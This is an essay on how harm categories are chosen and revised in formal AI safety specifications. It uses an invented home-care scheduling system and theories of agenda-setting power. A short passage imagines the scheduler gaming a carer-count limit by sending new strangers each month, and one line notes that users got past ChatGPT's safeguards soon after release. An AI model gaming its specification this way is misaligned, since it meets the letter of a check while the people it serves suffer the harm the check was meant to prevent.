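# The power of the first harm categories in AI safety specifications that are open to revision

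## What does a list of harm categories do in a verified AI system?

A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers write one when they want to prove something about a system, or at least estimate its chance of failure, before they let it act. A proof covers only the harms in the specification, so somebody has to decide beforehand which harms to include. That decision produces a harm ontology, which is the set of harm categories that a specification can refer to and the variables that define them. The first drafter is the person or body that writes the first harm ontology to go into use.

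Harm ontologies can change, and whether the first drafter's influence survives depends at least as much on committees, forms and deadlines as on mathematics. The mathematics comes first, though, because it determines the consequences of leaving out a category.

### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is the clearest setting for the question. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out and defended this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They object that current practice leans on testing, which can miss things. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Above some level of risk, they argue, AI developers should show in advance that the danger stays below a stated level, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already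 have to.

Their Definition 3.1 builds the guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification uses the world model's variables to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would include other road users, the weather and the car's own components. The specification might be an ordered book of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The verifier would check the driving software against both.

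The definition also sets three conditions. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability. The world model covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

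The words "ideally" and "relevant" in these conditions both matter for the list of harms. Because of "ideally", on a plain reading, a developer who sets the risk criteria alone can still meet the definition. Because of "relevant", modellers have to account for the effects that bear on the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the model need not be a complete model of the world. This is sensible, since nobody can model everything, but it means that a harm missing from the list will often be missing from the model too. For example, if no category concerns loneliness, a world model with no variable for loneliness still meets the conditions.

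An appendix to the same paper restates the definition in symbols. The system's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions, and m is the world model. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier, V_ψ, computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. The subscript shows that the verifier is tied to one specification, so the system must be checked again if ψ changes.

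Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much they cover, from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Anything short of Level 7 leaves something out, so in practice every harm ontology will be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm a vague predicate with contested edge cases, for which engineers often substitute a proxy that is easier to measure. Drafters also have little professional tradition to draw on. *The Missing Layer* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, argues that translating human intent into machine-checkable form is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline.

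### Harm as an event with a probability

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm as a binary variable H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not. When the system proposes an action, a guardrail estimates the probability that H = 1 and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The difficulty is that nobody knows which theory of the world is true. The authors ask the reader to imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote could go wrong, because the right member may be in the minority. Deferring to whichever member predicts the highest risk would be safe, but members differ in how plausible their theories are, and a far-fetched theory could forbid almost anything. So the guardrail keeps the theories that the data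 make reasonably probable and defers to the most pessimistic of those. Write x for the proposed action and its circumstances, τ* for the true theory and T for the set of plausible theories. Then, with high probability,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ the largest value of P(H = 1 | x, τ) for any τ in T.

This holds as long as the true theory had a nonzero prior probability and T is wide enough. If the right-hand side is below the threshold, the action can go ahead.

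The list of harms enters one step earlier, in the definition of H. Bengio and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation for an agent that moves from one state of the world to another. For each state that the action might lead to, the calculation multiplies the probability of reaching that state by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adds up the products. The first factor comes from the theory of the world, and the second comes from the definition of harm. If a state falls under no category on the list, its second factor is zero, so it adds nothing to the total however likely it is. The inequality remains true, and the guardrail works as designed.

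Their experiment is a small example of the same point. An agent chooses among ten arms of a gambling machine that explodes, ending the episode, whenever a reward exceeds a set level. The researchers counted explosions and rewards over 10,000 episodes under several guardrails. A guardrail that accounted for a very wide range of theories rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. These results measure how well a guardrail avoids explosions. The researchers chose explosions as the harm to avoid in one line, which is fair because they say they take the notion of harm as already specified.

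Their method does not, however, require developers to write the safety constraint down. It does need some process that generates data about harm, which they leave to future work, and whoever designs that process will have to decide which outcomes to record as harmful. They also discuss specifications in ordinary language, with a probability attached to each possible interpretation. An instruction such as "do no harm to clients" might, on some interpretations, cover harms that no drafter thought of. Omission is therefore most serious where the list is explicit and closed. With a looser instruction, whoever supplies the interpretations decides part of what it covers.

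### A home-care scheduler

In an invented example, a care agency uses an AI system to schedule home visits to older and disabled people. Every evening the system draws up the next day's rota, which sets which carer visits each client and when. The first drafter is a small team from the agency and its software supplier. Its harm list contains missed medication, falls and data breaches. The world model contains what these entries require, such as dose times, each client's risk of falling, travel times between houses and each carer's access to client records. H equals 1 if any of the three harms occurs, and a rota passes if the bound on the probability that H equals 1 is low enough.

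The list has no category for the distress caused by constantly changing carers. A woman with dementia may have a different carer each morning and have to explain again how she likes to be washed. The specification doesn't penalise a rota like this, so the certificate that comes with it is accurate. The specification may even favour such rotas, because it is easier to deliver every dose on time when the scheduler can move carers freely.

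The three harms on the list are reasonable choices because each is serious and fairly easy to count, and the agency probably keeps records of all three already. Distress over a succession of strangers is harder to count. Clients and relatives are best placed to report it, but they did not help draft the list.

### The exclusion critique and the reply to it

The exclusion critique holds that a formal specification leaves out harms that matter to people who had no part in writing it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) developed a version of it in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, three years before guaranteed safe AI. They report the view, common among queer theorists, that formal specifications of value typically exclude some groups in favour of others. Their own argument is that when developers choose features, the variables a model can represent, they may leave out some that people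 would have wanted to argue about. The choice also limits which objections anyone can express in the system's terms, so Dobbe and colleagues want developers to ask what forms of dissent the computation will rule out, and for whom that would matter. In the home-care case, it matters for the client's daughter, who can complain to the agency about the parade of strangers, although no variable in the model corresponds to her complaint.

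*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) suggests that harms to marginalised groups may be wholly unfamiliar to people in privileged positions, which could explain why a conscientious drafter would miss such a thing. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for finding disability-related harms in language models, fits that account. Its makers identified failures through workshops instead of starting from an existing list, and disabled contributors then shaped what counted as harm. The makers judged that the resulting harms went well beyond bias or preference. Gaps can also come from the source material. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) bases its taxonomy of AI harms on comments from Reddit, whose users skew young, male, American and highly educated. The paper warns that the taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to women, people who do not speak English, and older adults, who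 make up most of a home-care agency's clients.

Defenders of formal specification reply that the list can be revised. Dalrymple and colleagues count this openness among the main benefits of their approach. Regulators and outside observers can audit and discuss a concrete specification, and because developers must state the assumptions behind a guarantee, society can challenge the ones it finds unacceptable. This is a strong reply, because anyone who reads the agency's three entries can see what is missing. A scheduler trained on managers' past decisions might treat continuity of care just as badly, but it would have no written list where a relative could point to the error.

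Dobbe and colleagues also accept revision. They ask for channels of dissent at every major stage of development, and for the option of not building the system if the dissent persists. They differ from the defenders on how much a specification achieves by being open to revision, which depends on what happens to changes after people propose them.

### The four steps of a revision channel

A revision channel is any standing procedure for proposing changes to the harm ontology. Before the daughter's complaint can become a fourth category, someone has to propose the change, admit it for consideration, decide on it, and re-verify the system. Different people may carry out these steps.

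An agency might accept proposals from clients, relatives, carers, trade unions and inspectors, or only from its own staff. Dobbe and colleagues would ask whether the channel is clear, whether people can use it regularly, and whether they can present a concern as a matter of public interest. The last is hardest for a single family, because one upset client looks like a customer-service problem.

The gatekeeper decides which proposed changes are considered or put to a decision. This could be a product manager, an ethics board or a regulator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which borrows from guaranteed safe AI, proposes a rule for a related setting that every challenge must receive a response within a stated time. Auditors could check compliance automatically from a system's logs. The rule would stop gatekeepers from leaving complaints unanswered, but they could still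 refuse any proposal if they did so promptly. Under a stricter test from Dobbe and colleagues, operators must frequently consider proposals and try them out.

The decision might fall to the agency's management, a regulator, an assembly of clients or a general vote. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for votes in which a society decides which options it consents to. The simplest rule accepts every option that a fixed share of voters approves. Another protects minorities by giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. Under that rule, a fifth of the voters can block an option if none of them approves it and all of them prefer more than four-fifths of the available options to it. Families could use this veto against a harm list they found intolerable, but not to propose a new category, because the rules start from a given set of options.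 Whatever the rule, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

A vote in favour changes only the wording. Engineers still have to define distress in variables, perhaps as the number of different carers a client sees in a month, add those variables to the world model and verify the system against the new specification. The developer, the supplier or an accredited assessor will probably do this work, since few others have the skills or the access. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a funding call from a British research agency, describes a similar division of labour, in which domain experts refine the formal models and specifications while stakeholders deliberate over them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention letting a system operate only for a fixed period, after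 which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This could help, because an expiry date would at least give the agency a regular occasion to add new categories. Otherwise, engineers with other work could keep putting off a category that everyone has agreed on.

An agency could thus invite every client to propose changes and leave the remaining three steps to its supplier. Critics of formal specification argue that whoever drafts the first list keeps power over later ones, even when anyone may propose a change. Defenders answer that repeated revision removes the first drafter's advantage over time (the erosion reply). A third view is that whoever controls revision holds the power, whether or not they wrote the first list.

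## Why might the first drafter keep power when anyone may propose a change?

Suppose the care agency opens its revision channel to everybody. Clients, relatives, carers and inspectors can all propose new harm categories, and the agency promises to read every proposal. Someone who thinks that the first drafter still has the upper hand can argue as follows:

1. The first harm ontology is the default, so it stays in force whenever people fail to agree on a change.
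2. Whoever wants a change carries the burden, meaning the work, evidence and organisation that it takes to get the change adopted.
3. People have to make their case in terms that the existing ontology supplies.
4. Opening the channel lets more people make proposals, but it leaves the default, the burden and the terms as they were.

If these premises are true, the first list has an advantage over every proposed replacement. The daughter in the home-care example can complain about the constant change of carers, but the scheduler keeps producing certified rotas while she waits. She has to gather evidence that the changes distress her mother, whereas nobody has to gather evidence to keep falls on the list. She will probably also have to express the distress as something countable, because the engineers need variables.

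The premises support only the weak conclusion that an open channel alone does not answer the exclusion critique. Critics who want to conclude that revisability cannot answer it at all would have to show that every possible revision procedure preserves the default, the burden and the terms, which is hard to believe. An agency could let its list lapse every year, pay an advocate to prepare families' cases and accept complaints in any words. These measures might work badly, but the four premises cannot establish that they would.

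These premises also don't show that the first list's advantage extends to its drafters. If they chose three sensible harms and then moved to other jobs, the list might last for decades without benefiting them. To call this the first drafter's power, critics have to add that the list suits its drafters, or at least reflects their outlook. This is believable for the agency, which can fill its rotas more easily if it treats carers as interchangeable, but less obvious for the software supplier.

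The argument combines claims from political science and philosophy, most of them older than modern AI. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, apply the same theories of power to AI. They argue that forecasting systems in places such as hospitals and financial markets narrow the options before anyone makes a visible decision, and they want leaders to ask who chose a system's objectives, data and alert thresholds. They write about AI in institutions generally and do not discuss harm lists or how to amend them. Dobbe and colleagues come closer to the argument here. They claim that a model's features limit which objections people can express, which is nearly the same as the premise about terms.

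### Deciding what there is to decide

Around 1960, many American political scientists studied power by examining decisions. In his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl recorded for each decision who had initiated the successful proposal, who had vetoed someone else's and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. These were different people in urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

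The same method could mislead an observer of the care agency. If management accepted nine of the ten proposals that relatives made last year, the relatives would look powerful. But that count would leave out the daughter if she gave up when she saw a form asking whether her complaint concerned medication, falls or data.

E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (quoted in Carpenter's *Agenda Democracy*, 2023). Opponents rarely agree on what the issues are, because the choice of issues determines which conflicts take place, and this affects who has power. Schattschneider also thought that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the mobilisation of bias. A harm list can have this effect on a small scale. With falls on the list, the agency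 and the families can argue over how many falls are tolerable without yet having to settle whether clients should see familiar faces.

Political scientists call this agenda setting, which means determining which issues and options come up for decision, as distinct from choosing between them. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) built on their idea from a year earlier that agenda setting is a second "face" of power. They used the term nondecision-making for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This differs from a decision not to act. Management makes a decision if it considers the daughter's proposal and rejects it, but her grievance never comes up for decision if she stays silent because she expects no hearing.

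Their example comes from Springdale, a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied. The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders came from the professions, and that it settled all its business by unanimous vote. So they kept quiet, although no one had ordered them to.

Springdale also provides evidence that residents could change the agenda. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, points out that the same book describes a Community Club that pressed the village board for action. When a proposal had gathered enough support, the board gave way because it feared that the club's members would otherwise run candidates against it. But residents could only change the agenda by organising well enough to threaten the board's seats. This fits the premise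 about the burden rather well, since a woman with dementia and her daughter could not make such a threat.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that once people bring a hidden grievance into the open, those who benefit from the existing bias will probably have to use it against them directly and consciously, which puts the bias itself at risk. This helps the defenders of revision, because an open channel with a public record could have that effect. The agency would have to refuse the daughter's proposal in writing, where other families could read the refusal and add their names to the next proposal.

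*Power and Poverty* (1970), a later book by the same two political scientists, lists the points at which a demand can fail. Opponents can prevent anyone from voicing it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the people who decide, or wreck it when officials carry out the decision. These points closely match the steps of a revision channel. The daughter may never propose a category, the gatekeeper may refuse to consider one, and the engineers may leave an agreed category unbuilt. The gatekeeper and engineers need not be the people who wrote the first list. Nondecision-making therefore supports the claim about first drafters no better than it supports the view that power lies with whoever controls revision.

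Fung (2020), in *Four Levels of Power*, distinguishes laws and policies from the rules that govern contests over them, such as how hard it is to form a trade union or whether every proposed regulation must pass a cost-benefit test. He calls the second kind of rule structural power. One of his examples is the MKSS, an organisation of Indian workers and farmers that campaigned against corruption. It could get a single corrupt official dismissed or press for tougher penalties, but it also won a legal right to information, which other campaigners could then use. The daughter has a similar choice. She could propose a fourth harm category, which would help clients like her mother, or a right to see the agency's visit records, which would make the next family's case easier to prepare, whatever its subject. The burden is thus a rule that people can change, which weakens the strong conclusion.

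### When people lack the complaint, or the words for it

Bachrach and Baratz said in 1970 that an investigator who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. Lukes, in *Power* (1974, enlarged 2005), thinks this presumption is wrong because a person can exercise power over others by shaping what they want, so that no grievance arises. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, it seems natural to them, or they believe it is good for them. Relatives who have only ever seen a new carer each morning may think that home care is always like that. They will then propose no changes, and the agency may take their silence for satisfaction.

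Anyone who argues in this way risks claiming to know other people's interests better than they do. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that such arguments let an analyst accuse people of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree with him. Lukes answers that B, the person under power, identifies her own real interests when she chooses with relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of the other party's power. The agency could apply this idea by giving some clients the same carer for three months and then asking them and their families which arrangement they prefer.

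In the 2005 edition, Lukes also withdrew part of his original definition. He had said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He later thought this was a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because powerful people can also advance other people's interests. So a well-meaning team of drafters that protects clients from falls and missed doses can still have power over what the agency counts as harm.

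Even so, a harm list in a scheduling program is poorly suited to shaping desires, since most clients will never see it. The argument about first drafters doesn't depend on this deeper kind of power. Carpenter defines an agenda as the subset of items to which institutions or public political activity are restricted, and his items include vocabularies and methods as well as voting options. He says that restricting an agenda requires neither a change in anyone's core preferences nor false consciousness in Lukes's sense. His example is a citizen who does not realise that leaving financial matters to experts restricts the agenda. A relative who assumes that a safety list covers only physical injury is in much the same position.

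The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a related difficulty in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A person suffers hermeneutical injustice when people like her have had little part in forming their society's shared concepts, and the resulting gap keeps her from understanding an important part of her experience or getting others to understand it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly molested her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had to state why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and the office refused her claim. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

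The benefits office was open to Wood, as it was to anyone out of work, so her case shows how an open procedure can fail someone who lacks the words it requires. The daughter's difficulty is milder. She can say in plain English that her mother sees too many strangers, and care workers already speak of continuity of care, but the agency's model has no variable for it. Cases like hers, where the excluded person has a concept that the institution lacks, should be easier to put right, provided that someone at the agency is willing to translate the concept into a variable.

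Outsiders sometimes bring their own terms into a technical procedure. Carpenter cites research by Devin Judge-Lord (2021) on rule-making by American government agencies, where advocates of environmental justice appear to have got agencies to address justice when they change their rules. This is evidence against the premise about terms if the premise means that nobody can ever introduce a new one. It is consistent with the weaker claim that introducing a term takes organised effort that using an existing one does not.

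### Can anyone observe a decision that never happened?

The defenders of Dahl's method thought that trying to study nondecisions was hopeless. Polsby argued that for every event, infinitely many other things might have happened, so researchers need a way to tell which non-events matter. He was willing to count outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but not those that only an outside observer considered important. Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people will complain and they do not, someone may have exercised power over them or the theory may be wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

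Wolfinger also objected that the definition in *Power and Poverty* was so broad that a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. In Baltimore, the book counted as nondecisions conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's support for racial integration, which it said weakened the militants' bargaining position. A critic using such a broad definition could find the first drafter's power behind any harm list, including one that had just gained the daughter's category.

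Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argues that the concept of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from a general mobilisation of bias, a distinction that is useful for harm lists. An agency manager who deletes awkward proposals is exercising covert control, and an auditor might catch him. But a form with boxes for three kinds of harm can discourage complaints about a fourth even when no one is hiding anything, and catching the manager would not change that.

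Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the charge that a nondecision is a non-event. They conceded that no one can see a nondecision, but held that an investigator can observe the submerged grievance and the bias that acts on it. Lukes adds that difficulty in showing that someone has exercised power does not prove that nobody has, and that every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on a counterfactual about what the other person would otherwise have done. Open conflict supplies that counterfactual, since both sides have announced what they want. Without open conflict, researchers need independent grounds for thinking that people would have acted differently, and they have to specify the mechanism that stopped them.

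As an example of how to do this, Lukes uses Matthew Crenson's book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why many American cities had been slow to make air pollution a political issue. He first showed that pollution levels and the social make-up of the population could not fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

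Crenson's explanation centred on U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy. The company hardly had to oppose anything, because local politicians expected it to object and left the subject alone. East Chicago, where several firms owned the mills, shows what a city like Gary might have done without a single dominant employer. It therefore provides the counterfactual Wolfinger thought unobtainable.

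The comparison is good evidence, but it covers only two cities. Gary had both a strong party organisation and a dominant company, and East Chicago had neither, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed. People also sometimes have a reputation for power without having much of it. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which informants named a group of big businessmen as the city's most influential people. Most of these men favoured a law against compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it failed.

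Crenson's study also fits the argument about first drafters imperfectly. U.S. Steel had power in Gary because it controlled jobs and money at the time, and it had not written an early pollution ordinance that later residents had to amend. The case supports the claim that people can leave an available political channel unused for years because they expect it to be useless, but it also shows that this silence can end. A closer test would follow care agencies with similar clients, the same software and equally open channels, but different first lists. If categories missing from an agency's first list were added years later than at other agencies, or never added, the list would be the likely cause.

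### Power or luck?

Keith Dowding, a political scientist, argues in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) that scholars often mistake luck for power. Some groups regularly get outcomes they want because of their position in society, without having to do anything, which he calls systematic luck. A drafter who wrote down three obvious harms, and later found that leaving out a fourth saved money, might be lucky in this sense.

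Lukes would still call this power, because he applies the word to groups and institutions as well as individuals, and to effects that nobody intended. Bachrach and Baratz held in 1970 that people who create barriers to the airing of conflicts have power even if they do so unknowingly. But under their stricter 1963 definition, B is under A's power only if B complies for fear that A will take away something B values. Nobody has threatened the daughter, so by that definition the first drafter has no power over her.

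Theorists can go on defining power differently, and settling the definition would do little for the agency's clients. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can now keep the missing category out. If the original team still runs the software, knows about the complaint and can delay the change, it has a capacity that fits Lukes's later account of power. If the team has left, any remaining power belongs to whoever took over its decisions, and the agency's savings are luck. Dowding's objection therefore weakens the claim that first drafters as such hold power. It weakens the exclusion critique much less, because an unintended omission distresses the client just as much.

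Both explanations can be true at once. Lukes discusses cases where two people act on a third and either action would have been enough to produce the result, so removing just one would not change it. A three-box form and a dismissive gatekeeper could work in the same way. The agency might replace the gatekeeper, see no new kinds of complaint and conclude that families had been content all along, when the form was still preventing them from complaining.

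### Every list has a first author

Every constitution, tax code and school curriculum had a first drafter. Each first version stayed in force until people amended it, and those who wanted amendments had to argue for them, largely in that version's terms. If this is enough to discredit a set of harm categories, it discredits every standing rule. Doing without a written list would not remove the advantage of coming first, since a scheduling system trained on managers' past decisions also favours earlier choices.

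This objection refutes the strong conclusion, at least as a complaint about formal specifications in particular. A critic who accepts even one written rule as legitimate must allow that revision can sometimes make up for a partial first draft. The weak conclusion still holds, because revision processes that are formally equally open can differ greatly in what people achieve through them.

Carpenter suggests comparing agendas by how far they depart from what people want, counting significant minorities as well as the majority. He also asks whether the people an agenda disfavours can effectively contest it, and whether the departures are temporary or durable. Every agenda leaves things out, and he does not regard restriction alone as undemocratic. Since attention is limited, leaving some matters aside may even serve the public better.

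Two agencies could start with the same three harms and the same invitation to comment, yet differ in how much power the first drafter keeps. One sends somebody to investigate the daughter's complaint, finds other families with the same worry and adds a category within the year. The other replies politely that it needs statistical evidence, which only the agency itself could collect, and so gives the first drafter's choices lasting protection.

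The history of American slavery shows that people can have an open channel for proposals for a long time without changing the agenda. Opponents of slavery petitioned Congress in the early nineteenth century, but Carpenter reports that the congressional agenda did not reflect their petitions. Southern legislators acted together as a regional bloc to keep the subject off it. The campaigns did challenge the assumption, present in much earlier debate, that legislatures could not or should not deal with slavery. The Republican Party of the 1850s then formed around issues that antislavery campaigners had raised. Carpenter concludes from cases like this that scholars should judge campaigns by their long-run effect on agendas and public discussion, as well as by their immediate effect on laws. The outcome gives some support to defenders of revision, but a client in her eighties cannot wait decades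 for a harm category to be added.

More participation does not always help the people a list has left out. Wolfinger notes that giving the public a larger part in decisions can make those decisions more likely to preserve inequality, and he cites the referendum in which Californians repealed a fair-housing law. An agency that let all its clients vote on new categories might get one for late visits, which annoy almost everyone, and none for the distress of a few people with dementia. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* holds that challenging an established bias takes both wider participation and better-informed participants. The daughter would therefore need to find out how many other clients have a different carer every morning, and the agency holds those records.

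## How do defaults, burdens and vocabulary work inside a formal specification?

The home-care example can show how much each of these advantages might matter. Every figure for the agency in this section is invented. The agency has 1,000 clients, and its specification requires each client's probability of suffering any listed harm in a given month to stay below 1%. The verifier proves that this probability is at most 0.8%, so on average no more than eight clients a month suffer a missed dose, a fall or a data breach. In one month, 200 clients also suffer distress because their carers keep changing. The certificate is still correct because distress is not on the list.

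### The default

Suppose the daughter succeeds, and the agency adds distress to the list under the same 1% limit. The probability that a client suffers a listed harm is now at least 20%, from distress alone. It could be as high as 20.8% if no client suffers both distress and one of the older harms. The scheduler now exceeds the limit by a factor of about twenty, although it draws up the same rotas as before. If the older harms stay at 0.8% and affect different clients, the scheduler would have to reduce distress to below 0.2% to meet the limit, from 200 clients to fewer than two.

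The old proof still holds for the old list, but the agency no longer has a certificate for the rules in force. If those rules forbid an uncertified scheduler, staff have to plan 1,000 clients' visits by hand, and more clients may miss their tablets. The managers, the supplier and people who are happy with the present service therefore have a reason to oppose the amendment, even if they care about people with dementia. If the daughter had spoken up before the agency adopted the scheduler, they would have had no certificate to lose.

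How much clients stand to lose depends partly on the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues want guaranteed safe systems to have a trustworthy backup because switching off the main controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Home visits can't just stop either. With a decent backup, perhaps a simpler program that repeats last month's rota, clients could get by for a few weeks while engineers rework the scheduler. If there were no backup, a manager could honestly call the amendment reckless.

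Much of the trouble also comes from the single limit, which counts a month of distress and a broken hip as the same event. The agency could set a separate limit for distress, starting at 25% and falling to 5% over two years. The scheduler would pass on the first day, so nobody would lose a certificate. The families would get no relief at first, but the verifier would have to bound distress at every renewal, and later arguments would be about a number already in the specification.

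Safety engineers have long graded limits by severity. In nuclear energy and aviation, they use societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked researchers how to elicit such curves for AI systems. A curve that measures severity in deaths leaves out distress, however common it is, so somebody would have to choose another scale before the curve could include it.

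The default may become harder to change as more organisations adopt the same specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to spread the cost of safety over time, because once they have a satisfactory specification and scalable verification methods, checking each new system should be fairly cheap. If fifty agencies hold certificates under one shared list, adding distress to the list voids all fifty. But cheap verification would also make the certificates cheaper to replace, so the net effect could go either way, depending on how much of the cost comes from running the verifier and how much from changing the way the agencies send out their carers.

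### The burden

Before engineers can verify anything about distress, somebody has to supply everything in this table.

| What a new category needs | For distress over changing carers | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A predicate, meaning a statement that is true or false of each situation | "This client is in distress because her carers keep changing" | Clients and relatives, in ordinary words |
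| A measure, to tell whether the predicate holds | The number of different carers in four weeks, or a questionnaire score | Engineers, with help from someone who knows dementia care |
| Data | Past rotas, matched with reports from clients | The agency for the rotas, families for the reports |
| A causal model | How far distress falls when a client has three carers instead of twelve | Researchers, or the agency through a trial |
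| A threshold | The largest acceptable share of clients in distress | Whoever has the authority to set it |
| Re-verification | A new proof for the longer list | The supplier or an accredited assessor |

Falls, missed doses and data breaches needed all of this too, and the agency paid for it while the supplier was building the scheduler. The daughter starts with the first row.

A proposal can also be accepted and still need more work. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the specification limits each client to four different carers a month, the scheduler could comply by sending four strangers in May and four new ones in June. The families would then have to propose a better measure and take on the same burden again.

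Say that a properly documented proposal costs £2,000 to prepare and has a 0.3 chance of success, and that success would be worth £50 to each of the 200 clients in distress. Together they can expect

0.3 × 200 × £50 = £3,000,

which is £1,000 more than the proposal costs. One client acting alone can expect 0.3 × £50 = £15, and would have to spend £2,000 to get it. So the proposal is worth making, but no individual has a financial reason to make it.

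Economists call this a collective-action problem. The clients could split the cost at £10 each, which would leave each of them £5 better off on average. But a client who keeps her £10 benefits just as much if the others go ahead. Once fewer than 134 people contribute, each share is more than the £15 benefit a contributor can expect, and the plan fails. These clients have probably never met, since the agency visits them at home, and some have dementia. The agency doesn't have this problem. If leaving distress off the list saves it £5,000 a year, the whole saving goes to one organisation, where one manager can decide to fight for it.

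The daughter may well give up her evenings to a proposal because she is angry, but an agency that wants to hear about missing harms shouldn't rely on anger. It could accept a one-page form that takes half an hour to fill in. If the form cost a client less than £15 in time and trouble, and had the same chance of success, one person would have enough reason to send it. A paid advocate who bore the £2,000 would also solve the problem. Inviting more people to make proposals wouldn't solve it, because the £15 and the £2,000 would stay the same.

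### The evidence gap in incident logs

The 0.3 chance of success depends heavily on evidence. If it fell below 0.2, the 200 clients together would expect to gain less than the £2,000 they had to spend, so even a perfectly organised group would do better not to act. The agency's own records could lower the chance that far.

When something goes wrong on a visit, staff fill in an incident form whose only codes are for medication, falls and data. In one month, the relatives of 30 distressed clients call the office. Six of the clients had refused their tablets because they didn't know the person offering them, so staff record six missed doses. Nobody records the other 24 calls, because no code fits them. At the end of the year, the gatekeeper searches the log for incidents of distress and finds none.

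If r is the share of clients in distress and q is the chance that staff record a case under that heading, the expected number of entries each month is 1,000 × r × q. Without a code for distress, q is zero, so the count is zero whether r is 0% or 20%. An empty log is therefore no evidence for either figure over the other. A gatekeeper who reads it as a sign that distress is rare has made a statistical mistake that ten more years of the same log would not correct. Reward learning, in which a system infers people's goals from data such as their choices, has a comparable limit. Dalrymple and colleagues report that even an infinite amount of data from most such sources cannot identify the goals uniquely.

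The six refusals may also make matters worse by raising the count of missed doses. Engineers who want to lower that count might let the scheduler send whichever carer is free at eight o'clock, which would mean more visits from strangers. Meanwhile, the agency gathers more evidence about the listed harms every year, so it can tighten its bound on falls while the evidence about distress remains anecdotal.

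Monitoring the scheduler in use could help a little. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. If clients refused tablets more often than the model predicted, a monitor could flag the discrepancy, but only as a problem with medication, and someone would still have to ask the clients why they refused. If distress affected none of the variables in the model, the monitor would detect no discrepancy.

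Anyone with the client list could close the gap cheaply by surveying 100 clients picked at random. The survey would find about 20 in distress, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, which is enough to show that the rate is far above 1%. The daughter, who has no client list, would need a right to demand such a survey.

### Missing predicates and missing variables

Some missing harms can be added to the specification with just a new rule, because the world model already contains the relevant facts. Others depend on facts the world model doesn't contain.

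If the scheduler's world model records which carer visits which client, an engineer can count the different carers each client sees in four weeks and write a rule that caps the number at four. This rule needs a new predicate but no new data. Distress is harder to capture. Two women may each see eight carers in a month, and one enjoys the company while the other hides in the bathroom. If the model describes both women by the same values, every rule written in its variables must treat them alike.

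Let a(w) be the model's description of a real situation w. A specification can express a harm only if no harmful situation has the same description as a harmless one. If a(w) = a(w′) but only w is harmful, no rewording of the specification can distinguish the two, and the modellers have to add a variable, such as whether the client recognises the carer at the door.

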